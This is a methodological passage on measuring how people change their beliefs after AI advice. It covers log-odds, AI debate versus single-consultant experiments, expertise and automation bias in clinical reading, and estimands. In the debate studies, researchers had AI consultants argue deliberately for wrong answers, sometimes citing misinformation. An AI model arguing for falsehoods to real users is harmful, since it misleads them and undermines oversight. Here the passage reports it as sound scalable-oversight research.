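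Kovach and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explaining the arithmetic of such a bonus rule in detail makes people report less truthfully, so they told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus. They also randomly selected the answer that counted from all those given before and after the AI's recommendation, which gave people a reason to take the first answer seriously. Yaniv paid a bonus only for final estimates, so students had less reason to think hard about their first ones.

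### Percentage points and log-odds

Subtracting a rater's first probability from the second gives the change in percentage points, but the same evidence should move raters by different numbers of points depending on where they start.

Suppose the AI presents evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this evidence triples the odds that the claim is true. A rater who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A rater who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, or 96.4%. The first rater moved 25 percentage points and the second moved 6.4, although both responded to the evidence in the same way.

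Log-odds put the two raters' changes on the same scale. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so tripling the odds always adds ln 3, or about 1.1. The first rater's log-odds rise from 0 to 1.1, and the second's from 2.2 to 3.3. A researcher who looked only at percentage points might conclude that confident people are harder to persuade, even though these two raters were equally responsive.

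Percentage points are still the better measure for some purposes. Moving from 45% to 55% changes which answer a rater chooses, while moving from 90% to 97% doesn't, even though it is about three times as large in log-odds. Log-odds also exaggerate small movements near the ends of a slider. Going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, and log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, which many raters give as answers.

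### How far people move on an AI's recommendation

Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, who each judged 160 photographs. After their first answer, participants saw an AI's prediction of whether the person pictured was more likely over or under 21. The AI was right on 76% of the photographs. The participants' first answers were right on 62% and their final answers on 66%, so most people would have done better by copying the AI.

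If people updated their stated beliefs by Bayes' rule, a given recommendation would multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, but the actual factors differed greatly. When the AI said "over 21" to people who had put the chance at 10% or less, their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%, an 18-fold increase in odds. People who had started between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points on average, roughly a 1.4-fold increase.

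The AI's accuracy gives a rough benchmark. It labeled 83% of the people over 21, and 30% of everyone else, as "over 21", so an "over 21" recommendation should multiply the odds by about 2.8, assuming the AI and the participant make unrelated mistakes. That would move a participant from 2.5% to about 7%, or from 45% to about 69%. Participants who had been nearly certain therefore moved much too far, while those who had been unsure moved much too little. The researchers had told half of the participants these accuracy rates, but both halves responded similarly.

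The large movements may have been reasonable. People who are right only 62% of the time have little reason to be 97.5% sure, and being contradicted by the AI may have reminded them of that. If so, the first number they gave on the slider wasn't quite the right belief to use in a Bayesian calculation.

People who were already fairly confident hardly reacted when the AI agreed with them. If they started out more than 62% sure that someone was over 21, an "over 21" recommendation no longer raised their belief on average. In contrast, *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that people became more confident when good advisers agreed with them. The results may differ because the AI's short message didn't indicate how sure it was.

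Kovach and colleagues found that a model based on Bayes' rule, even with adjustable distortions, predicted average beliefs less well than two alternatives. One alternative assumes that people move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the recommendation, and stay where they are if their belief already fits. No model described everyone, and fewer than half of the participants had a clear point beyond which they stopped moving. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues favoured the Bayesian kind of model, with the radiologists giving the AI too little weight.

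How far a rater's belief moves therefore depends strongly on where it started, and converting to log-odds doesn't remove this dependence. Comparing how far two groups moved can mislead if their starting beliefs differed.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with firm views

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who already disagreed about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States, shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and a balance of backgrounds, and selected 68 who had taken enough time and answered thoroughly. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

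The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then questioned either two AI debaters over three rounds or one AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

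| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, but those figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The difference was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy, and for sceptics it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2).

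The initial answers also show that sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges on the specific claims, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of what they knew about masks or antibodies.

Because the researchers recorded judges' first answers, they could also separate consultants who agreed with the judge from those who didn't. Judges kept a right answer 49% of the time when a consultant wrongly contradicted it, and corrected a wrong answer 75% of the time when a consultant rightly contradicted it. Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. Sceptics kept 61% of their right answers, compared with 39.5% for mainstream judges.

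Recording judges' initial answers can't fix one weakness in the comparison between debate and consultancy. Every judge did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. Debate may have looked better partly because its judges were more careful and had more practice.

### New technologies and judges with weaker views

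Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weak beliefs. They wrote statements about ten technologies and discoveries, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. A person's general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

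The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs, and randomly removed people from a group that was too large. Each person took part in only one session, so that one debate couldn't affect how they judged the next. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued both sides of each debate in three turns of up to 100 words, and also acted as the consultant. The full project kept 507 of about 690 recruits across five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80.

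| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Right general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), though none of the changes within the smaller groups was. Consultancy did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, a larger increase than debate produced.

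The two sets of judges started 10 points apart in accuracy. Accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, so more than half of the 18.8-point difference comes from the gap in starting accuracy. A simple test gives p ≈ 0.03 for the difference in changes and p ≈ 0.24 for the difference in final accuracy, so a reader could call debate's advantage significant or not depending on which comparison they prefer.

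The low start probably made debate look more effective than it was. Judges who begin at 41% have more wrong answers to correct, and a group that starts unusually low by chance tends to do better when measured again anyway. Carro and colleagues warn that judges with wrong beliefs may have gained more partly because they had more room to improve.

Two of the other experiments help check this, because their judges also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The judges improved from 52% to 63% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three experiments, 324 judges went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points instead of 16.

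### Counting movement in each direction

A fairer comparison would track the answers that started wrong separately from those that started right. The published results of both studies contain enough information to do this.

| Experiment | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
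| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it seldom led people to abandon right answers. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided judges by initial confidence. At every confidence level, debate led to significantly fewer changes from right to wrong than consultancy did, but the two did not differ significantly at any level in changes from wrong to right.

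The rates in the table can also be used to correct for the groups' unequal starting points. If both of Carro and colleagues' groups had started at 50% and changed their answers at these rates, the debate group would have ended at about 62% and the consultancy group at about 49%. This 14-point gap lies between the two estimates above and is probably a better guide than either.

This pattern is the strongest argument for recording beliefs first, because final answers alone couldn't have revealed it. For oversight, it matters whether a method helps people discover that they are wrong or protects them from a misleading AI. On this evidence, debate mostly protects them. However, some of the switching may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a person who is guessing may guess differently when asked again. Neither study included judges who answered twice without hearing from the AI in between.

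### Asking the same people or a separate group

A study can also get a baseline from separate raters who answer without help, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did with AI judges. Carro and colleagues accept that this baseline accounts for judges who already know the answer.

The researchers preferred to question the same raters before the AI spoke, rather than a separate group, because they wanted to know who changed their minds. A separate group gives only an average, and an average of 41% before and 58% after could come from many different combinations of corrections and new mistakes. With each rater's first answer, the researchers could count both, measure changes in confidence, and balance the raters with right and wrong general beliefs in advance.

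Asking the same people before and after the AI speaks also requires fewer participants. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, 23 of 92 judges changed their answers, 19 for the better. A split this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.003 by chance, before any correction for multiple tests. If the same percentages had come from two separate groups of 92, twice as many participants, the probability would have been about 0.03.

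The main reason to use a separate group, or separate questions, is that a rater's first answer may influence the second. Khan and colleagues used separate questions for this reason. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggest that people might use advice better if they held off forming their own opinion. With AI judges, researchers can prevent the first answer from influencing the second by putting the same question to a fresh copy of the model that has no record of the first.

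Neither baseline measures a rater's wider knowledge of the field, which could help them judge the AI's reasons.

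## The case for comparing raters at different levels of expertise

Some researchers expect raters' wider knowledge of a subject to change how people respond to AI, so they want to measure it. They recruit raters with different amounts of expertise and report results for each level, rather than choosing only raters who know nothing about the subject or averaging the results across all raters.

A hospital buying diagnostic software has to decide whether to give it to trainees, specialists or both, and results averaged over both groups don't help it choose. Comparing the groups also matters for safety. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, summarise earlier findings that novices are more likely to follow an AI blindly, while experienced users can work out when to ignore it. If that is right,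 putting an expert in charge of an AI gives some protection against its mistakes. Most of the experiments that test this involve doctors.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

Researchers usually group raters by credential, years of practice, accuracy without help, or self-rated knowledge.

Credentials are the easiest sign of expertise to check. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) counted radiologists as experts at reading chest X-rays. Their less expert group was doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

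Researchers can divide raters more finely by years of practice, but they use different cutoffs. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, counts fewer than 5 years as low experience and 10 or more as high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), the three "very experienced" readers had worked in radiology for 8, 9 and 18 years, so the review's cutoffs would put two of them in the middle group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, reports that the studies defined junior readers too inconsistently to compare them reliably with senior readers.

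Self-ratings are cheap and can cover a narrow subject. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 online participants how well they could identify plants and animals, on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were 2.0 for plants and 3.4 for animals, so one person could be fairly expert on one picture and a novice on the next. (How far such ratings match real knowledge is a separate problem.)

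Raters' accuracy without help is the closest measure of how informed they are, but it is easy to misuse. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. When the researchers measured unaided error and improvement with AI on the same cases, the weaker radiologists seemed to gain far more. Each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points more improvement. This was regression to the mean, since part of the weaker radiologists' error was bad luck on those cases. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

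Grouping raters by accuracy instead of training can even reverse a result. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), reanalysed four medical experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. One of their measures is how much clinicians' agreement with the AI rises after they see its answer, corrected for chance. On MRI scans, with no explanation from the AI, sub-specialists were influenced less than specialists with less specialised training (0.04 against 0.12). When the researchers divided the same doctors by the accuracy of their first answers, the more accurate half was influenced more (0.11 against 0.03). Campagner and colleagues warn that they did not correct for making many comparisons, and that the numbers mainly illustrate their method.

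### Separating knowledge from susceptibility

A standard way to analyse such a study is a regression with an interaction between advice and expertise:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × advice + b₂ × expert + b₃ × (advice × expert) + error

Here *advice* is 1 for raters who see the AI's advice and 0 for the rest, *expert* is 1 for experts and 0 for novices, and the error term covers everything else that makes scores differ. Suppose each question has two options, the advice is always wrong, and the groups score as follows.

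| Raters | Without advice | With wrong advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Experts | 80% | 60% | −20 points |

The coefficients are then:

- b₀ = 60, the novices' accuracy without advice.
- b₁ = −40, the effect of the advice on novices.
- b₂ = 20, the experts' lead over novices without advice.
- b₃ = 20, the effect on experts minus the effect on novices. Adding b₁ and b₃ gives the effect on experts, −20.

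When the advice is wrong, experts are 40 points more accurate than novices. Half of that gap existed before they saw any advice (b₂), and the other half arose because wrong advice reduced experts' accuracy less (b₃). A study that gives everyone advice can measure only the total gap.

Even a positive b₃ doesn't show that experts examine advice more carefully. The numbers above come from the simple model in the first section, in which 20% of novices and 60% of experts know the answer. Everyone else guesses when alone and copies the AI when they see its answer. Experts who don't know the answer are as gullible as novices who don't, and b₃ is positive only because fewer experts lack the answer. To find out whether expertise also protects people in other ways, researchers need to compare experts and novices on questions that both groups are equally likely to get right alone.

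Right advice also needs to be analyzed separately from wrong advice. In the same model, right advice would raise novices' accuracy from 60% to 100% and experts' from 80% to 100%, so b₃ would be −20. If the AI were right half the time, averaging over right and wrong advice would show no effect on either group.

The same equation works when expertise is a scale rather than two groups. For plant pictures, Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.25 for seeing the AI's suggestions and −0.01 for its interaction with self-rated knowledge. The 0.25 is the predicted gain at a rating of zero, which the scale doesn't allow. The predicted gain is about 24 percentage points at a rating of 1 and about 19 at a rating of 6. But the interaction's standard error was also 0.01, so the results are compatible with knowledgeable people gaining much less than others or slightly more.

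### Why an interaction needs a larger sample

Such uncertainty is common, because interactions are hard to measure. Suppose *N* raters divide equally among the four combinations of advice and expertise, and scores within each combination have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of advice is the difference between two means of *N*/2 raters each, with a standard error of

√(2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N*) = 2σ/√*N*

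The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four means of *N*/4 raters each. Its standard error is

√(4 × 4σ²/*N*) = 4σ/√*N*

With equal numbers of novices and experts, the standard error of the interaction between advice and expertise is twice that of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many raters. Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. If wrong advice lowers novices' scores by 12.5 points and experts' by 7.5, the average effect is 10 points but the interaction is only 5. Detecting an effect half as large again takes four times as many raters, so detecting the interaction takes sixteen times as many raters as detecting the average effect.

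With a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 126 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting the interaction. If only a tenth of the raters are experts, detecting the interaction takes about 5,600. Having every rater work both with and without advice can reduce these numbers a lot, but detecting the interaction still takes four times as many raters as detecting an average effect of the same size.

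Researchers who can't recruit that many people often test each group separately and compare whether each result is statistically significant, but this can mislead. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct advice, sometimes with the relevant area marked on the image. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians who weren't radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The paper's title reflects the first result. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the 2.3-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The experiment therefore gives hardly any evidence that the marks helped one group more than the other, and the regression had no term for that interaction.

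### How experts respond to wrong advice

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues showed 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. The label did not significantly affect participants' accuracy, although radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI.

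When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists got both cases wrong and 28% got both right, so they were right about 50% of the time. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right, so they were right about 38% of the time. The reported gain from right advice was 40 points for radiologists and 38 for the others. Radiologists were therefore ahead by about 13 points when the advice was wrong and about 15 when it was right, but their accuracy, measured in percentage points, depended on the advice just as much.

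*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result. In this experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Raters | With right advice | With wrong advice |
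|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Other physicians | about 75% | about 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |

All three groups of mammogram readers did about equally well with right advice, but the very experienced readers did much better than the others with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, treats the difference between each group's scores with right and wrong advice as a fall in accuracy, and concludes that experience weakened the effect without removing it. But that difference doesn't show how much worse readers did than they would have alone, and the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't tested performance without AI, according to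 the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If very experienced readers would have scored 70% alone and inexperienced ones 45%, wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by about 25 points. The 2021 chest X-ray experiment didn't test readers without advice either.

### Experts and novices who start out equal

A few experiments have found that experts and novices are about equally accurate without advice, which makes it easier to see whether the two groups treat advice differently.

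Kim and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each reader saw every scan with and without the AI's markings, at least four weeks apart. The AI had wrongly marked a place on ten of the scans. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both called those places certainly clear 63% of the time. With it, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. This is the clearest sign that expertise can make people less susceptible as well as more accurate, but each group had only three readers. The AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%. The very experienced readers already found 94% without it, so they had little to gain from following it.

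In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific. After brief training, participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without help, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online participants 71.4%. The researchers then added labels from GPT-4 and arranged for 80% of them to be right.

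| Participants | AI right: alone | AI right: with label | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 74.9% | 79.4% | 48.4% | 34.0% |
| Online participants | 77.7% | 86.6% | 46.4% | 24.5% |

Wrong labels lowered the tutors' accuracy by 14 points and the online participants' by 22. Right labels raised it by 4.5 and 9 points, respectively. The tutors apparently followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong, which suggests general reluctance rather than skill at spotting mistakes. Because the AI was usually right, this reluctance made the tutors less accurate overall than the online participants (70.3%, compared with 74.2%). At these rates, the tutors would do better only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

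The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that tutors made significantly fewer errors than online participants when the label was wrong, but that comparison doesn't account for how each group did without labels. If each person's scores with and without labels were unrelated, the two groups' gains would differ by only slightly more than one standard error, and so would their losses. The researchers' test of whether AI help affected the two groups' overall accuracy differently was not significant (p = 0.34).

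A larger study of dermatologists points the same way. Küper, Lodde and colleagues, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's answer, which was right for 19. Before seeing the AI's answers, those with up to five years' experience were right 63.5% of the time, and those with more were right 64.1% of the time. Despite this similar accuracy, dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight. Their lower trust led them to keep more of their right answers and correct fewer of their wrong ones. The effect was tiny. Each year of experience reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001, or 0.02 over 20 years. Overall, dermatologists rarely changed their answers, correcting 10% of their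 wrong answers when the AI was right and keeping 86% of their right answers when it was wrong.

In two of the experiments that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, the AI also influenced less experienced people more. For heart traces, the chance-corrected measure of influence was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts, again without explanations. For endoscopy videos, with 274 participants, it was 0.18 for trainees and 0.13 for specialists. The novices reading heart traces changed about a quarter of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis, mostly for the better.

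Expertise seems to offer some protection from wrong advice, but probably less than it appears from the raw scores. Part of the apparent protection comes from experts knowing more answers beforehand, and part from experts following all advice less, including good advice. There is little evidence that experts are better at telling good advice from bad. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.0 points below right advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians, so the radiologists noticed more of its faults. But they still made the wrong diagnosis about half the time when the advice was wrong.

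### Who gains from AI advice

If novices follow advice more and have more to learn, they should gain more from an AI that is usually right. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that, across studies of fractures, trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists improved the most. The 2025 review of cancer imaging found a similar pattern in several studies, though many of the groups it compared had only one reader.

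Yu and colleagues didn't find this among radiologists. They tried to predict each radiologist's gain from AI based on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. The half with the lower predicted gains reduced their average error by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, and the other half by 0.07. Individual results ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse, but experience didn't explain this variation. Each group's average was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Because it compared radiologists only with one another, it also doesn't contradict findings that trainees and non-specialists gain more than specialists.

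The quality of the AI's predictions mattered much more. Predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while those more than 80 points off increased it by 17 points. Better radiologists generally still outperformed their colleagues when using the AI.

Some of the best readers may do worse with help. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without older software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discerning readers, but reduced detection of harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discerning. The size of this loss is very uncertain because it is based on only six readers and 15 cancers (95%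 interval 3 to 26 points), but it is a reason not to assume that the most skilled people can use a fallible tool safely.

### Other differences between experts and novices

Researchers can randomly assign who sees advice but not who is an expert, so a difference between experts and novices may have causes other than expertise. In two studies, the effect of expertise can't be separated from that of age. Chen and colleagues' tutors were 22 years old on average, and none was over 29, while the online participants averaged 39. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced readers were all women aged 26 to 30, and the very experienced ones were all men aged 36 to 50.

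Pay and motivation often differ too. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists were unpaid volunteers, whereas people on recruitment sites usually work for money and may want to finish quickly. Professionals may also carry habits from work into the experiment. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI's finding even if they doubted it, a concern that a student reading the same scan for an experiment would not have.

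Experts may also know more about AI, or have had worse experiences with it. In a 2023 experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated their own knowledge of AI higher than other physicians did, and that higher self-rated knowledge was associated with greater accuracy. When researchers were planning *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography study, a senior radiologist told them that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software, so they recorded participants' use of such tools separately from how often and how recently participants had read mammograms. This is a sensible precaution, but adjusting for recorded differences can't account for unmeasured ones.

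Expert samples are often small because experts are busy and expensive. One of the four experiments in Campagner and colleagues' analysis had seven orthopaedists, divided among residents, specialists and sub-specialists. Researchers sometimes make up for this by asking each expert to judge many cases. Kim and colleagues based their sample size on the number of readings and collected 360 from nine people. That many readings can show precisely how those nine people behave, but they provide much less evidence about how other radiologists would.

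Credentials are also a poor guide to whether someone knows the answer to a particular question. In Kim and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers missed far more aneurysms than very experienced readers, but the two groups were equally good at recognising that the places the AI would wrongly mark were clear. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, about as many radiologists got both cases with misleading advice right as got both wrong. Radiologists also scored poorly on one difficult case even when the advice was right.

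Raters who know the relevant fact may still be swayed by an AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports on trainee doctors who assessed breast images alongside an AI's estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had still put the image in the right category, the trainee changed the patient's recommended care to fit the estimate 19% of the time. Under the simple model, informed raters ignore the AI, but these trainees sometimes followed it on the decision that would matter most to a patient.

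Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing the same people on subjects they know well and subjects they don't. For example, Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues showed participants pictures of plants and animals, and a participant's age, pay and attitude to AI are the same for both. The plant and animal pictures may differ in other ways, so a good design would include people with opposite strengths, such as botanists and zoologists. Researchers could also teach a randomly chosen half of the participants about a subject before testing everyone with AI advice. Random assignment would show whether the knowledge they gained changed how they used the advice, though a short course can't reproduce ten years of experience in radiology.

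## The case for keeping every rater and stating the target first

Specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, first ask whose responses the study is about. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of an average effect even with informed raters included, as Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan explain in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024). Researchers still have to decide which people that average should cover, but they can do so without excluding any raters.

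### Three averages from one experiment

According to *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023), researchers state an estimand by first specifying the population, then details such as the treatments to compare and the outcome to measure.

Every rater has two possible outcomes, one after seeing the AI's argument and one without it. The argument's effect on that rater is the difference between them. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time, so they estimate average effects. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation* (2025) distinguishes the average effect in the sample, in a subgroup of the target population, and in the whole target population.

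Suppose an AI's argument for a false claim raises belief in it by 20 percentage points among uninformed people and by 5 points among informed people. A researcher recruits a sample that is 90% uninformed, but only 40% of the people who will use the system are uninformed.

| People covered | Share uninformed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the study | 90% | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points |
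| Uninformed people only | 100% | 20 points |
| People who will use the system | 40% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 points |

All three averages are correct. Someone who wants to know how badly the argument could mislead a person with no relevant knowledge needs the average of 20, and someone estimating its effect on the system's users needs the 11. The 18.5 depends on whom the researcher happened to recruit.

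*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) gives a general formula. With separate groups of people, it becomes

average effect = Σ(share × weight × effect) / Σ(share × weight)

where the shares are those of each group in the population and the sums run over the groups. Each set of weights defines a different target. Giving everyone a weight of 1 produces the population average, and giving informed people a weight of 0 produces the effect on the uninformed. Screening out informed raters is therefore also a choice of target, even if the researchers don't describe it as one.

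The right population depends on how people encounter AI-written text. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so its users may be mostly uninformed about the questions they ask, even if the general public isn't. People who come across an AI-written article in a news feed haven't been selected for not knowing about its subject.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking a claim's scope by trying to write the claim as one sentence that names the population, the comparison and the limits of the result. In this example, a researcher could write that reading the argument, compared with not reading it, raised belief by 18.5 points in a sample that was 90% uninformed, and that the effect on better-informed people could be much smaller.

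### Measuring knowledge to make estimates more precise

Randomisation balances knowledge on average, but the groups in any single experiment can still differ. Suppose 40 of 100 raters know the answer to a two-option question, the other 60 guess, and the AI's advice has no effect. A random split into two groups of 50 puts an average of 20 informed raters in each. But in about 15% of splits, one group gets at least 24 and the other at most 16. With 24 informed raters in the AI group and 16 in the other, the groups would on average score 74% and 66%, so useless advice would appear to raise accuracy by 8 percentage points.

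Blocking prevents this. The researcher measures knowledge first, then randomly assigns half of the informed raters and half of the uninformed ones to see the advice. Both groups contain 20 informed raters, so an uneven split can't produce the 8-point gap. In this example, differences between informed and uninformed raters account for 29% of the variance in scores. Removing that source of error improves precision as much as recruiting 40% more raters would. Bai and colleagues note that ordinary standard errors don't reflect this improvement, so researchers need a formula that accounts for blocking.

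*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both expertise and AI literacy before randomisation, and blocking on them in studies with fewer than 500 people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large study that did something similar. Its researchers tested whether an unreleased AI model gave non-experts more help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats than internet access did. They tried to give their three groups the same mix of experience with language models, and they screened people by subject knowledge because their target was non-experts.

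If researchers have measured knowledge but haven't blocked on it, they can adjust for it afterwards with a regression:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × advice + b₂ × knowledge + b₃ × advice × (knowledge − sample average) + error

The coefficient b₁ is the average effect of the advice across the whole sample. In the unlucky split above, the regression would compare raters with the same level of knowledge, so the apparent 8-point effect would disappear on average. A rater's initial belief can serve as the knowledge variable, since it usually helps predict the final belief.

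Many researchers leave out the last term before the error. Bai and colleagues warn that omitting it can make the estimate less precise than not adjusting, if the two groups differ in size and the effect varies with knowledge. Including it prevents this loss of precision in large samples, but the usual standard errors may then be too small for conclusions about a wider population.

Both blocking and adjustment depend on measuring knowledge before raters see the AI's output, because the output might change what they know.

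### Reweighting the sample to match the target

To get from 18.5 points to 11, a researcher gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Uninformed raters get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and informed raters get 0.6/0.1, or 6.

Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) show in *Worth Weighting?* that the gap between the two averages equals the covariance, across the population, between a person's relative chance of being in the sample and the effect on that person. In the example, each uninformed person is 13.5 times as likely to be in the sample as each informed person, and the covariance is 7.5 points. If the argument affected both groups equally, the covariance would be zero, and recruiting too many uninformed people would not create a gap.

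Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives a few raters much of the weight. If the study has 1,000 raters, its 100 informed raters receive 60% of the weight. The estimate is then only about as precise as one from 265 raters recruited in the target's proportions, assuming responses vary equally in both groups.

Miratrix and colleagues found that weighting made little difference in real survey experiments run through the polling company YouGov, and they suggest that unweighted results are often enough to establish whether an effect exists. But those samples were already broadly representative. Weighting matters much more when a sample has more than twice the target population's share of uninformed people, at least for estimating the size of the effect.

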